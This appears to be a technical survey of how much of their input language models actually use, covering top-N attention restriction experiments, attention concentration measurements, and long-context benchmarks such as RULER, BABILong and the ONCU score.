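A gradient measures how the model responds to a very small change in its input, while deleting or replacing a token is a large change. On Jin's synthetic tasks, a common gradient score, which multiplies the gradient by the token's embedding, correlated at 0.18 to 0.33 with the effects of replacement. RIFT reached 0.52 to 0.63 on the same tasks.

Gradients seem adequate for measuring how influence varies with position on average, but much less reliable for identifying the tokens behind a particular answer. Herasimchyk's team repeated their 256-token measurement by setting one embedding at a time to zero and recording the change in the score of the model's top choice. The resulting profiles differed from the gradient profiles by an average of 0.06. On the same scale, rollout from attention alone was off by 0.62.

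Averaging also introduces a bias against texts where the model is confident. When a model gives its top choice a probability p, that probability changes with the token's score at the rate p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. Herasimchyk's team averaged the raw gradients before scaling them, so texts with confident predictions counted for very little. Those could include texts in which a distant name determined the answer.

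Using the loss instead of the probability would weight texts differently, because the gradient of −ln p is the gradient of p divided by −p. Within one text, every token's gradient is divided by the same number, so the shares are unchanged once they are scaled to sum to one. In an average over texts, a text whose chosen token had a probability of 1 percent would contribute 100 times as much as it does when the probability is used.

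The effective receptive field depends even more on which token the gradient is taken at. When the Routing Transformer predicted a chapter number, it depended heavily on a heading 2,300 tokens earlier, and a gradient taken at that number would probably show the heading's influence. A gradient taken a few words later, at a "the" in the chapter's first sentence, might show almost no influence from before that sentence. The effective receptive field could therefore differ by more than 2,000 tokens between two predictions on the same page.

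## Does the share of the input that a model uses fall as the input grows?

To measure how much of its input a model uses, an experimenter can remove tokens from anywhere in the input and find the fewest the model needs to avoid too much extra loss. Attention distance and receptive fields instead measure how far back the tokens it uses lie. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, removed tokens at four input lengths and found that as the input grows, the amount used rises but the share used (the amount divided by the input length) falls. The rise is well supported for inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. The fall is less well supported because it depends on how much extra loss counts as acceptable.

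### Keeping only the top-ranked tokens

The test works on a finished model, without retraining:

1. At each position, every head computes its attention weights over all the tokens so far, as usual.
2. The head keeps its N largest weights as they are and sets the others to zero.
3. It adds up the values of the kept tokens, multiplied by their weights, and passes the result on.
4. Every head in every layer does this, so the upper layers rank tokens using vectors that the restriction has already changed.
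5. The experimenters compare the average loss with that of the unrestricted model, then try another N.

With ℓ for the average loss, the relative damage is

$$\Delta(N) = \frac{\ell_N - \ell_{\text{full}}}{\ell_{\text{full}}}$$

The effective attention set size is the smallest N that keeps Δ within a chosen tolerance of 1, 5 or 10 percent. All heads share the same N, but each attends to its own set of tokens. The team tested powers of two and then narrowed the range. Because the loss sometimes rises slightly when N grows, a smaller, untested N might also meet the tolerance.

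These tolerances are looser than they seem because they apply to loss rather than perplexity. If the full model's loss is 2.4, a 5 percent tolerance allows a rise of 0.12, which raises perplexity by about 13 percent. The 1 percent tolerance allows perplexity to rise by 2.4 percent, more than the 1 percent that Khandelwal and colleagues allowed when they estimated that their LSTM used 200 tokens of context.

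On 1,024-token stretches of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, most of the nine models needed few tokens at the 5 percent tolerance. Gemma-2-9B needed 12, Mistral-7B 14, Llama-3-8B 16, Qwen-2.5-7B 33 and Llama-2-7B 85, but the older Gemma-7B needed 226. Using the same number of randomly chosen tokens did far more damage, so a large attention weight helps identify tokens that matter. Ranking tokens by weight multiplied by the length of the value vector made a clear difference only for Llama-2-7B, which then needed 60 instead of 85.

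### The amount rises and the share falls

For the length test, Mudarisov and colleagues took 50 documents each from the OpenWebText and WikiText collections. From each document they cut inputs of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens that all ended at the same token. At every length they scored only the last 128 tokens.

As in the truncation tests, fixed targets keep the difficulty constant. They also leave out positions near the start, where the restriction has little or no effect. If N is 57, the first 57 positions keep their full context, and including them in the average would make the model look less dependent on its context than it is. When the team scored every token of the 2,048-token inputs instead, the estimate dropped from 57 to 30 for Llama-3-8B and from 504 to 394 for Gemma-7B.

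The table gives the effective attention set size on OpenWebText at the 5 percent tolerance, with the share of the input in brackets.

| Input length (tokens) | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 10 (3.9%) | 16 (6.3%) | 76 (29.7%) |
| 512 | 17 (3.3%) | 31 (6.1%) | 150 (29.3%) |
| 1,024 | 32 (3.1%) | 43 (4.2%) | 280 (27.3%) |
| 2,048 | 57 (2.8%) | 78 (3.8%) | 504 (24.6%) |

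The share fell for all three models because the input grew eightfold while the amount used grew 4.9 to 6.6 times. On WikiText, the amount used grew 4.1 to 6.6 times.

The tolerance tightens as the input grows, because it is 5 percent of the full model's loss and the extra text lowered that loss by about 0.3 in every case. To check whether this explained the growth, the team repeated the calculation with the allowed rise fixed at its 256-token value. The amounts still grew, from 10 to 54 for Llama, 16 to 72 for Qwen and 76 to 496 for Gemma.

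The improvement in the full model's loss also means that the longer inputs contained more useful information, which may be why the models needed more tokens. The 5 percent tolerance is large compared with that improvement. At a loss of 2.4, it allows a rise of 0.12, about 40 percent of what the model gained from the additional 1,792 tokens.

### Does the share keep falling?

The choice of tolerance matters a great deal. Here are the results for Llama-3-8B on WikiText at all three.

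| Input length (tokens) | 1% tolerance | 5% tolerance | 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 24 (9.4%) | 10 (3.9%) | 6 (2.3%) |
| 512 | 57 (11.1%) | 18 (3.5%) | 11 (2.1%) |
| 1,024 | 121 (11.8%) | 34 (3.3%) | 17 (1.7%) |
| 2,048 | 241 (11.8%) | 66 (3.2%) | 33 (1.6%) |

At the 1 percent tolerance, the share rises, partly because of the choice of denominator. In a 256-token input, the last 128 targets have only about 192 tokens before them on average, while in a 2,048-token input they have about 1,984. Dividing by the number of preceding tokens instead gives 12.5, 12.7, 12.6 and 12.2 percent, so by this measure the model needed about an eighth of its context at every length.

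This is the only one of the six combinations of model and collection in which the share at the 1 percent tolerance was higher at 2,048 tokens than at 256. The share fell in the other five, though not always steadily. Qwen's share on OpenWebText dropped from 10.5 to 7.1 percent by 1,024 tokens and then rose to 8.0.

The four figures in the 5 percent column fit the formula 2 + L/32 exactly, where L is the input length. Dividing by L gives a share of 1/32 + 2/L, which falls as L grows but never goes below 1/32, or 3.1 percent. At 2,048 tokens the share is already down to 3.2 percent. Its fall over these four lengths therefore doesn't show that it would fall much further on longer inputs.

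The formula does not fit Llama's OpenWebText figures, where each added token raised the requirement by about 0.027 tokens between input lengths of 256 and 512, by 0.029 between 512 and 1,024, and by 0.024 between 1,024 and 2,048. If the rate stayed near 0.025, the share would level off at around 2.5 percent. But Gemma's rate fell at each step, from 0.29 to 0.25 to 0.22.

Mudarisov and colleagues also fitted power laws, in which an exponent below 1 means that the share falls and an exponent of 1 means that it stays constant. On the two collections, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.67 for Qwen, 0.91 and 0.86 for Gemma, and 0.85 and 0.91 for Llama. The 95 percent interval included 1 for Llama on both collections and for Gemma on OpenWebText, so only Qwen's share clearly fell on both. The team does not claim a general law.

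### Rescaling the kept weights

Setting weights to zero removes the dropped tokens' contribution to a head's output. It also shrinks the output, because the remaining weights no longer sum to one, and the layers above were trained on outputs of normal size. To separate the two effects, the team divided each kept weight by the sum of the kept weights, so that they summed to one again.

Let M be the share of attention weight on the kept tokens, μ_S the weighted average of their value vectors, and μ_T the weighted average for the dropped tokens. The errors in the head's output are then

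$$e_{\text{zeroed}} = (1-M)\,\mu_T, \qquad e_{\text{rescaled}} = (1-M)(\mu_T - \mu_S)$$

If the value vectors have a single entry, M is 0.5, and the values average 1.0 for the kept tokens and 0.9 for the dropped ones, the error is 0.45 without rescaling and −0.05 with it. Rescaling removes almost all of the error when the dropped tokens carry nearly the same content as the kept ones, but it can increase the error when they carry something different.

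In an extreme case, every token has the same value vector and receives the same weight. If the next layer needs at least 95 percent of the normal output, a head without rescaling must keep 244 of 256 tokens, or 1,946 of 2,048. The required N grows in proportion to the input even though the text contains only one piece of information. With rescaling, one token is enough at any length.

On OpenWebText inputs of 1,024 tokens, at the 5 percent tolerance, rescaling had these effects:

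| Model | Weights left as they were | Weights rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 226 | 7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33 | 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 8 |

Gemma-7B went from needing by far the most tokens to needing the fewest. Its large set size is therefore a poor measure of how much text it draws on. A few sensitive heads may account for much of that size. Restricting only the lowest layer of Gemma-7B to 128 tokens per head raised the loss by 71 percent, and restricting just one head in that layer raised it by 62 percent. Since all heads share one N, one sensitive head can raise the figure for the whole model.

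The team could not confirm that the rescaled and unrescaled runs used the same stretches of text. Different text could not explain a difference as large as 226 versus 7, but it might explain 14 versus 8. More importantly, they never ran the rescaled version on the fixed targets at all four lengths, so it is unknown whether the set size would still grow as the input went from 256 to 2,048 tokens once the outputs had their normal size. This is probably the largest gap in the evidence.

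### N does not count distinct words

An N of 57 is the number of tokens selected per attention head, not the number Llama-3-8B uses as a whole. The model has 32 layers of 32 heads, so its heads make 58,368 selections from 2,048 tokens for a single prediction. Those selections could all fall on the same 57 tokens or, if the heads differ, together cover the whole input. Tokens that serve only as attention sinks also count toward the 57.

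The tokens a model attends to also change from one position to the next. Lian, Zhai and Liu (2026) measured this in *RefineKV*, which develops a method to speed up generation. For each query, they selected the tokens with the highest weights until these held 90 percent of the attention. Each query needed 17.6 percent of the stored tokens on average, but the selections of all the queries combined covered 96.4 percent. A large gap remained after they removed the 64 most recent tokens from each query's selection, so nearby text did not explain the difference.

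A model can therefore use a small share of its input for each prediction and nearly all of it over a whole answer. This matters for programs that save memory by permanently discarding tokens. Lian and colleagues found that three such methods had clearly worse perplexity on Wikipedia text than choosing the best tokens afresh for each query with the same budget.

### One fixed fact and a growing background

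In natural text, a longer input brings both more useful information and more tokens that compete for attention. To hold the information constant, Mudarisov and colleagues used BABILong, a benchmark that scatters facts through books. Each of their 100 questions depended on one supporting sentence, and the model chose its answer from six places, such as the kitchen or the garden. They kept that sentence and increased the background text from nothing to about 4,000 tokens. They tolerated a rise of up to 0.10 in the loss on the answer.

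| Background (tokens) | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 32 | 64 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 128 | 16 | 256 | 64 |
| 2,000 | 256 | 32 | no size up to 256 passed | 256 |
| 4,000 | 316 | 64 | 760 | no size up to 256 passed |

Most of these estimates come from tests only at powers of two, so a true value could be little more than half the one shown. Still, three of the four models needed many times more tokens to preserve their answers, even though the supporting sentence was the same.

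The attention rankings suggest why. Averaged over models, the number of background tokens that ranked above a token of the supporting sentence rose 50-fold. The sentence's share of the attention fell to 44 percent of its starting value, and the proportion of its tokens among a head's top 64 dropped by 64 percentage points. Each background token became less likely to outrank the sentence, with the chance falling from 44 to 17 percent in Llama-3-8B, but the number of background tokens grew about 110-fold, which more than made up for it. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not (2026)* reports that attention also predicts when retrieval fails.

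A simple model captures this. Suppose an attention operation needs K particular tokens out of L, and ranks all of them by score. To be sure of including all K, it must keep every token down to the lowest-ranked one that it needs. The set then contains the K needed tokens and every other token that scores higher than the weakest of them. There are L − K other tokens. If each has the same probability p of outranking that weakest token, the expected size of the set is

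$$E[N] = K + (L-K)\,p$$

With K = 4 and p = 0.01, the expected size for an input of L = 1,004 tokens is 4 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 14 tokens, or 1.39 percent of the input. For L = 10,004, it is 4 + 10,000 × 0.01 = 104 tokens, or 1.04 percent. The expected size grows more than sevenfold while its share of the input falls, even though the operation still needs only the same four tokens.

Dividing the formula by L gives a share of p + K(1 − p)/L, which approaches p but never goes below it. Before the division, the formula has the same form as 2 + L/32 and would match it if K were about 2 and p about 3 percent. The match is suggestive at best, because N comes from more than a thousand heads at once and the need to preserve the size of the output could produce the same line.

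Whether the share levels off depends on how p changes as the input grows. The next table compares a constant p with one that starts at 0.01 and falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the input length.

| Input length (tokens) | p stays at 0.01 | p falls with length |
|---|---|---|
| 1,004 | 14 (1.39%) | 14 (1.39%) |
| 10,004 | 104 (1.04%) | 36 (0.36%) |
| 100,004 | 1,004 (1.00%) | 104 (0.10%) |

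The BABILong measurements suggest that p falls, since individual background tokens became less likely to outrank the fact. But they average over all the tokens of the sentence and all the heads, whereas the formula's p is for the weakest needed token. The formula also assumes that the competing tokens' scores are independent, which is unlikely for neighbouring words in a book.

The results with rescaled weights weaken the case for competition as the main cause. Qwen needed 16 tokens both with no background and with 4,000 tokens of it. Gemma needed 32 in both cases, and Mistral went from 8 to 16. The heads that matter for the answer probably still ranked the fact near the top, even though the average over all heads had dropped. At a looser tolerance of 0.20, however, Gemma's requirement grew from 8 to 32.

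Even without any restriction, the models got worse at the task as the background grew. Qwen's accuracy fell from 70 to 47 percent, compared with 17 percent for guessing. Preserving a poor answer can take few tokens, so Qwen's low figure of 64 tokens may partly reflect how little it was getting from the fact.

### Evidence from longer inputs

Attention weights are easier to measure than the effect of removing tokens, and they have been measured on longer inputs. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, recorded the smallest set of positions that held 95 percent of a head's attention in Llama-3.3-70B, using 1,000 traces. This set grew from about 32 positions with 2,000 tokens of context to about 140 with 32,000, so its share of the input fell from 1.6 to 0.4 percent. Its size grew roughly with the square root of the context length, with a fitted exponent of 0.53 ± 0.08.

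This fall is much clearer than the one in the loss measurements. By Mudarisov's calculation, if attention scores followed the same bell curve at every input length, the share of tokens holding 95 percent of the weight would stay constant. It would be 36 percent for a standard deviation of 2, 8.8 percent for 3 and 0.9 percent for 4. For the share to fall, the scores must spread out as the input grows, or a few positions must hold a large part of the weight at every length.

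Attention sinks hold a large part of the attention weight. In Llama 3.1 405B, the start marker took almost 80 percent of it. If the same were true of Llama-3.3-70B, a window holding 95 percent of the weight would contain the marker and only three quarters of the weight on everything else. The window also shows where the weight goes, but not whether the model could do without the other 5 percent.

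Other measurements of attention vary widely. *RetrievalAttention (2024)* gave a version of Llama-3-8B a 100,000-token prompt and found that the top 1,000 tokens, or 1 percent, held 89 percent of the attention on average. In a different setting, Lian's team needed 17.6 percent of the tokens to reach almost the same level. Comparing studies therefore reveals little about the effect of input length. Within one setup, *SampleAttention (2024)* found that the proportion of tokens a model could ignore while keeping 95 percent of its attention rose as the input grew. The test asked the model to find one planted sentence, so most of the added text was irrelevant by design.

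The best evidence on tasks comes from *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested six methods of restricting attention in Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models on nine tasks with inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. With only a twentieth of the usual attention, the models' scores were about 33 percent lower at 16,000 tokens, 26 percent lower at 32,000 and 20 percent lower at 64,000. To keep the drop at 20 percent, the models needed about a tenth of the tokens at 16,000, a fifteenth at 32,000 and a twentieth at 64,000, or roughly 1,600, 2,100 and 3,200 tokens. The number of tokens needed doubled while the input quadrupled, which again matches growth with the square root of the input length.

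A 20 percent drop is large, however. When Nawrot and colleagues allowed only a 10 percent drop, a fifth of the tokens was enough at both 16,000 and 32,000, and the saving at 64,000 was modest. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern: the share fell under loose tolerances but hardly changed under a strict one. The methods also choose tokens imperfectly, often in blocks, so these budgets include extra tokens to make up for their mistakes. The share needed also varied by task. Accuracy on questions about a single passage barely fell when the methods kept a twentieth of the tokens, but on tasks that drew on scattered or plentiful information, some methods lost accuracy even when they kept a half or a third.

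Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, report evidence against a falling share. They studied 20 models and let each attention head find its true top-ranked tokens, which avoided errors from imperfect selection. On LOFT, a set of question-answering tasks, they restricted heads to a fifth or a fiftieth of the tokens and compared inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The same restriction did about as much harm at both lengths, but it should have done less at 128,000 if the needed share fell with length. The team suggests that current models do not adapt their retrieval to longer inputs and would need training to do so.

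That test had only two levels of restriction, so it could miss a gradual change. It also could not determine whether the requirement fell for models that lost nothing at a fiftieth, such as the larger Qwen3.5 models. The restriction applied only while the models wrote their answers, after they had processed the prompt with full attention, so the vectors of recent tokens could already hold content from distant ones. Joshi and colleagues found that on a hard set of 32,000-token tasks, Qwen3.5-27B scored nearly as well as usual when each head could use four retrieved tokens and 64 sink tokens. Some of that model's layers do not use ordinary attention, so information could still pass through them despite the restriction. Mudarisov's procedure is more demanding because it restricts every position from the beginning of the text.

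Engineers still have to choose a token budget despite this disagreement. *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention (2026)* argues from theory that a fixed number of tokens becomes fragile as sequences grow, and recommends increasing the number with the square root of the length. Nawrot's team also concludes that the budget should grow more slowly than the input.

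### What remains unmeasured

No published work measures the effective attention set size on ordinary text beyond 2,048 tokens, which is about a 500th of a million-token window. For Llama-3-8B on WikiText at the 5 percent tolerance, the line 2 + L/32 and a power law with a fitted exponent of 0.91 both come within about two tokens of every measured value, but at a million tokens the line gives 31,252 tokens and the power law about 18,000. Neither figure is a forecast. At the 1 percent tolerance, a set that filled an eighth of the million-token window would be 125,000 tokens.

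Measurements of the 95 percent window stop at inputs of 32,000 tokens, and comparisons of task scores under restricted attention stop at 128,000. Nawrot's results at 128,000 cover only two model families and two methods, partly because Gemma scored near zero at that length even without restriction. For inputs of several hundred thousand tokens, nobody appears to have tested how the loss changes when tokens are removed, with fixed targets and rescaled attention weights, or how many distinct tokens all the heads together would choose. Outside researchers can't run such tests on the leading commercial models, because the tests require changing the attention weights inside every head and the makers sell access only to the output.

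## Up to what input length do models still do a task reliably?

Outsiders cannot restrict the attention heads of a commercial model, but they can send it questions and score the answers. That is enough to measure reliable length, and most studies follow the same procedure:

1. Choose a task with answers that a program can check, and a way to lengthen the input without changing the question or the answer.
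2. Generate many examples at each of several lengths, such as 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens.
3. Set a pass mark, such as 85 percent correct.
4. Report the longest length at which the model meets it.

With A(L) for the accuracy at length L and τ for the pass mark, the reliable length is

$$L^{*} = \max\{\,L : A(L') \ge \tau \ \text{for every tested length } L' \le L\,\}$$

Some studies report the longest length at which a model passes, without requiring it to pass at every shorter length. The two rules give different results only if accuracy falls below the threshold and then recovers at a longer length, which can happen by chance when there are few examples.

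### RULER and its pass mark

Early tests of long inputs mostly used the needle-in-a-haystack task, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides one sentence in a long stretch of essays, such as one that gives a "magic number" for a keyword, and then asks the model for the number. By 2024 many models did this almost perfectly at any length they accepted, so the test no longer separated good models from bad ones.

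Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, kept that task and added 12 harder ones. The 13 tasks fall into four groups:

- **Retrieval.** The text contains one or several planted numbers, and the model must return one of them, all those that share a keyword, or those for several keywords.
- **Tracing.** Lines such as "X1 = 12345", "X2 = X1" and "X3 = X2" stand far apart in filler text, and the model must name every variable that equals 12345.
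- **Aggregation.** The input is a long list of words, and the model must find the most common ones.
- **Question answering.** The paragraph with the answer stands among many unrelated paragraphs from the same collection.

The team generated 500 examples of each task at lengths doubling from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and averaged the 13 task scores at each length. They set the pass mark at 85.6 percent, the score of Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, on inputs of 4,000 tokens.

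All 17 models in the study had nominal windows of at least 32,000 tokens. The paper reports that only half of them performed satisfactorily at that length, but by its own scores ten did, and an eleventh missed the pass mark by 0.2 points. Only Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro still passed at 128,000 tokens, with 94.4 percent. These models are now more than two years old, so the result is out of date, but the table applies three different pass marks to their scores to show how much the choice of mark matters.

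| Model | Nominal window | Reliable length at 80% | At 85.6% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 128K | 128K | 64K | 32K |
| GLM4 9B | 1M | at least 128K | 64K | 16K |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 64K | 64K | 32K |
| Yi 34B | 200K | 64K | 32K | 16K |
| GradientAI's Llama 3 70B | 1M | 64K | 16K | 16K |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 32K | 16K | 16K | 8K |

The input length up to which a model counts as reliable depends on the score required. GPT-4 was reliable over its whole window at a threshold of 80 percent, over half of it at 85.6 percent and over a quarter of it at 90 percent. GLM4's reliable length changes at least eightfold across the same thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 85.6 to 80 percent raises the reliable length of GradientAI's model from 16,000 tokens to 64,000, because its score declines slowly and falls below 85.6 percent just before 32,000 tokens.

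A fixed pass mark also mixes how well a model does the tasks at all with how quickly it gets worse as the input grows. LWM, a 7-billion-parameter model with a million-token window, scored 82.3 percent at 4,000 tokens, which was already a fail at the shortest length, but it lost only 17 points between there and 128,000. Qwen2 72B started at 96.9 percent and passed up to 32,000 tokens, but lost 43 points over the same range. Ranking by reliable length puts Qwen2 far ahead, which is right for most purposes, even though longer inputs hurt LWM less.

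The average over 13 tasks also hides differences between them. Hsieh and colleagues tested Yi 34B on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. It found a single planted number almost every time, but its score fell by about 15 points when it was asked for eight. On one word-counting task with 128,000 tokens, more than 80 percent of its output was a string copied from the worked example at the top of the prompt, which did not happen on short inputs. The team also warned that nobody had verified that their synthetic tasks predict performance on real documents, and advised against preferring RULER to more realistic tests.

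### Where the "10 to 20 percent" comes from

The claim that language models use only 10 to 20 percent of their context comes from *BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark published two months after RULER. It hides short factual sentences in the text of old books. The simplest questions depend on one sentence, such as "Mary traveled to the office" for the question "Where is Mary?" Harder ones require the model to combine two or three sentences. To say where the milk is, for example, it must find that Mary picked up the milk and that she then went to the hallway.

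The team called accuracy above 85 percent satisfactory and accuracy below 30 percent a complete failure. On the one-sentence questions, most of the 34 models passed only up to 4,000 tokens. These are the exceptions, with the share of the nominal window that each length amounts to:

| Model | Reliable length, one-sentence questions | Nominal window | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16K | 128K | 12.5% |
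| Llama 3.1 70B | 16K | 128K | 12.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 70B | 64K | 128K | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64K | 1M (as listed in RULER) | 6.4% |

The paper's own text gives a range of 5 to 50 percent, which "10 to 20" summarizes. By this measure, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranks below GPT-4, even though it was one of the two models that passed at the greatest length, because Google advertised a larger window. Halving the advertised window would double the share a model "uses" without any change to the model.

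The figure holds only for the easiest questions. On the two-sentence questions, only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 85 percent without any book text, and no model reached it once the sentences were inside a book, so by the same rule no model used any of its window. On the three-sentence questions, the best scores were below 80 percent, and the median model got 38 percent right with no book text. If a model fails without any book text, its problem is with the question, and testing it on longer inputs can't show much about how it handles length.

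The 10 to 20 percent figure does not mean that models ignore the rest of the text, though people often repeat it that way. Suppose GPT-4 answers 86 percent of questions correctly at 16,000 tokens and 80 percent at 32,000. With a threshold of 85 percent, its reliable length is 16,000 tokens, an eighth of its window, but it still finds the right sentence in most of the 32,000-token inputs. At either length, the model needs only one sentence of the text to answer. Kuratov and colleagues note that their 85 percent threshold is not universal and that testers should adapt it to the task.

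They also tried retrieval, in which a separate program picks out passages that resemble the question and gives the model only those. It reached about 60 percent on the one-sentence questions at every length, but failed badly on the others, since "Mary travelled to the hallway" doesn't resemble a question about milk. Two years later, Belcak's team built search agents that scored 92 and 94 percent on BABILong, probably because an agent can search for "milk" and then for "Mary". Very small models also did well after training on the task itself. One with 137 million parameters carried a few memory tokens from each segment of text to the next. It trained on inputs of up to 16,000 tokens and kept high accuracy up to 10 million. So the questions can be answered at lengths where GPT-4 failed.

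### One model, several lengths

At the same input lengths, Verma tested Qwen3-8B on three tasks: returning four planted strings, finding the most common words in a list, and following a variable through six updates spread across the text. Each cell gives the number of correct answers in 30 trials.

| Input length (tokens) | Four planted strings | Most common words | Six-step tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
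| 2,000 | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| 8,000 | 30 | 30 | left out |
| 16,000 | 30 | 29 | 9 |
| 28,000 | 30 | 27 | 10 |

Verma left out one cell because two records of it disagreed. With a pass mark of 85 percent, Qwen3-8B is reliable up to at least 28,000 tokens for finding strings and counting words. For tracking, the limit is somewhere between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens. Verma recommends reporting a range like this because nobody had tested the model at an exact length such as 10,000.

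The larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B got all 30 tracking questions right at every length up to 28,000. That fits RULER, where the 34-billion-parameter version of Yi held up much better than the 6-billion one, although both were trained on the same mix of data up to the same context length. Size is not the only factor, since Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model of about the same size as Qwen3-8B but with a different design, also got every tracking question right. This does not show that the design made the difference, because the two models were also trained differently and Verma used a different version of the serving software for the Qwen3.5-9B run.

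With only 30 trials, the word-counting result at 28,000 tokens could easily come from a model whose true accuracy is above or below 85 percent. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 85 percent would get at least 27 of 30 right about a third of the time. The fall from 30 correct answers to 9 is far too large to be due to chance.

Mistakes in the test itself are harder to catch. In Verma's first version of the string task, the model found all the strings in 25 percent of trials when there were four and in 85 percent when there were eight. More strings should not make the task easier. The program that placed the strings had put more of them near the end of the text when there were eight, and those easier positions outweighed the extra work. Verma threw the result out and fixed the positions. If the error had made eight strings look harder than four, as expected, it would probably have been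 mistaken for a real finding.

The cap on answer length and the rule for extracting the final answer from a reply can also move a score across a pass mark, even when the model and the input stay the same. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 0.08 percent when it could write only 8 tokens and 93 percent when it could write 1,024. A model that reasons at length before answering can hit a cap that another model never reaches, and a tester who doesn't check for cut-off answers will record a failure to use the context. Verma scored one set of replies with three extraction rules and got accuracies from 55 to 90 percent, so the model passed an 85 percent mark under one rule and missed it by 30 points under another.

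### Failures at 100 tokens

The most pessimistic figures come from Paulsen (2025), *Context Is What You Need*, which introduced the term "maximum effective context window". The paper tested 11 models on four types of problem, according to *Ingest*, a set of reading notes on it. Some leading models failed with as few as 100 tokens in the context, and most were much less accurate by 1,000. All fell short of their nominal windows, by as much as 99 percent.

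A hundred tokens is about 70 words. In RULER, GPT-4 scored 96.6 percent on inputs of 4,000 tokens, and even Mistral 7B scored 93.6, so models could handle texts of that length well before Paulsen's test. If a leading model of 2025 fails on 70 words, most likely the problem was hard for it at any length, or the amount of work grew with the text. In counting or sorting, for example, a longer list means more items to handle, and a single slip makes the answer wrong. A model that handles each item correctly 99.9 percent of the time will get a list of 100 items right 90 percent of the time and a list of 1,000 items only 37 percent, even if it ignores none of the text. Paulsen found that the effective window varied with the type of problem, as one would expect if the problems differ in how fast their difficulty grows.

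The "99 percent" needs the same caution as BABILong's share, because it is relative to window size. A model with a 128,000-token window that stops passing at 1,280 tokens falls short by 99 percent. A model with a million-token window that passes up to 10,000 tokens also falls short by 99 percent, although it handles about eight times as much text.

None of this makes the measurements wrong, and anyone planning to run that kind of problem on that model would want to know that it fails early. But the result doesn't show that models in general stop working after 1,000 tokens, and it can't separate a weakness with long inputs from a weakness with the task.

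### Comparing the full input with the evidence alone

One way to separate them is to run the same question with only the relevant passages. If a model fails there too, length is not to blame. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, turns this into a score called ONCU, short for oracle-reference normalized context utilization. The "oracle" is an imaginary helper that knows which passages contain the evidence. Each question goes to the model under four conditions: with no evidence, with the full long input, with passages picked by a retrieval program, and with only the passages that human annotators marked as evidence. The score for the full input is

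$$\text{ONCU} = \frac{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{evidence}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

where each S is the average answer score under that condition. The retrieval condition has a score of its own, with the retrieved passages in place of the full input. An ONCU of 1 means that the model did as well with the long input as with the evidence alone, and 0 means that the long input helped it no more than having nothing.

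Here are two imaginary models with the same score on the full input:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Full input | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Evidence alone | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ONCU | 0.63 | 0.25 |

The models would score the same on an ordinary benchmark, even though Model B could already answer half the questions from its training and got little out of the text.

ONCU also changes how to read scores on the hardest BABILong questions. Suppose guessing among six places gives 17 percent, and a model scores 38 percent with the bare sentences and 30 percent with the same sentences inside a book. By BABILong's own standard, 30 percent is on the edge of complete failure. But the model kept 13 of its 21 points above guessing, which gives an ONCU of 0.62.

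Xia tested five open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, and collected 18,000 answers. On synthetic questions, the models gained less from the evidence when it was inside a long input than when they received it in compact form. This shows a length effect more clearly than a falling accuracy curve does, because the questions, the evidence and the model are the same in both cases. On two sets of more realistic questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the models did better with the full input than with retrieved passages. Stronger retrieval programs narrowed some of the gaps but did not reverse the result.

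That seems to conflict with Belcak's finding that searching agents match or beat models that read everything, but the tests differed. Xia's retrieval program chose passages before the model started, and the model could not get more, whereas Belcak's agents could search again.

ONCU has weak points, most of which Xia discusses. Its denominator, the amount the evidence adds to the score, must be positive. If a model does as well without the evidence as with it, the ratio is meaningless, and Xia excludes that group of questions. A small denominator makes ONCU unstable, because if the evidence adds only 0.02 to the score, a change of 0.01 in the full-input score moves ONCU by half its range. The marked passages do not always give the highest possible score, since annotators may leave out a neighbouring sentence that helps, so ONCU can exceed 1. Averages over groups cap such values at 1, so two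 groups with raw scores of 1.3 and 0.5 average 0.75 instead of 0.9. Because the exclusions differ from model to model, the averages do not cover the same questions, and Xia reports ordinary answer scores alongside them.

### Lost in the middle, and found again

Even when the task, input length and pass mark are fixed, the result can depend on where the evidence is in the input. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) made this widely known. In one test, it varied the position of a document containing the answer to a question among other documents. In another, it varied the position of one entry in a long list of keys and values. Accuracy was best when the relevant item was near the beginning or the end and worst when it was in the middle.

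A tester who always puts the evidence last will therefore report a longer reliable length than one who puts it halfway through the input. *Needle Threading* (2024) tests many combinations of length and position, finds the frontier beyond which retrieval becomes unreliable, and takes the shortest length on that frontier as the model's effective length. The model should then be reliable up to that length wherever the evidence is. The paper measures length in characters, which allows comparison between models with different tokenizers. Most of the models it tested had effective lengths far below their advertised limits.

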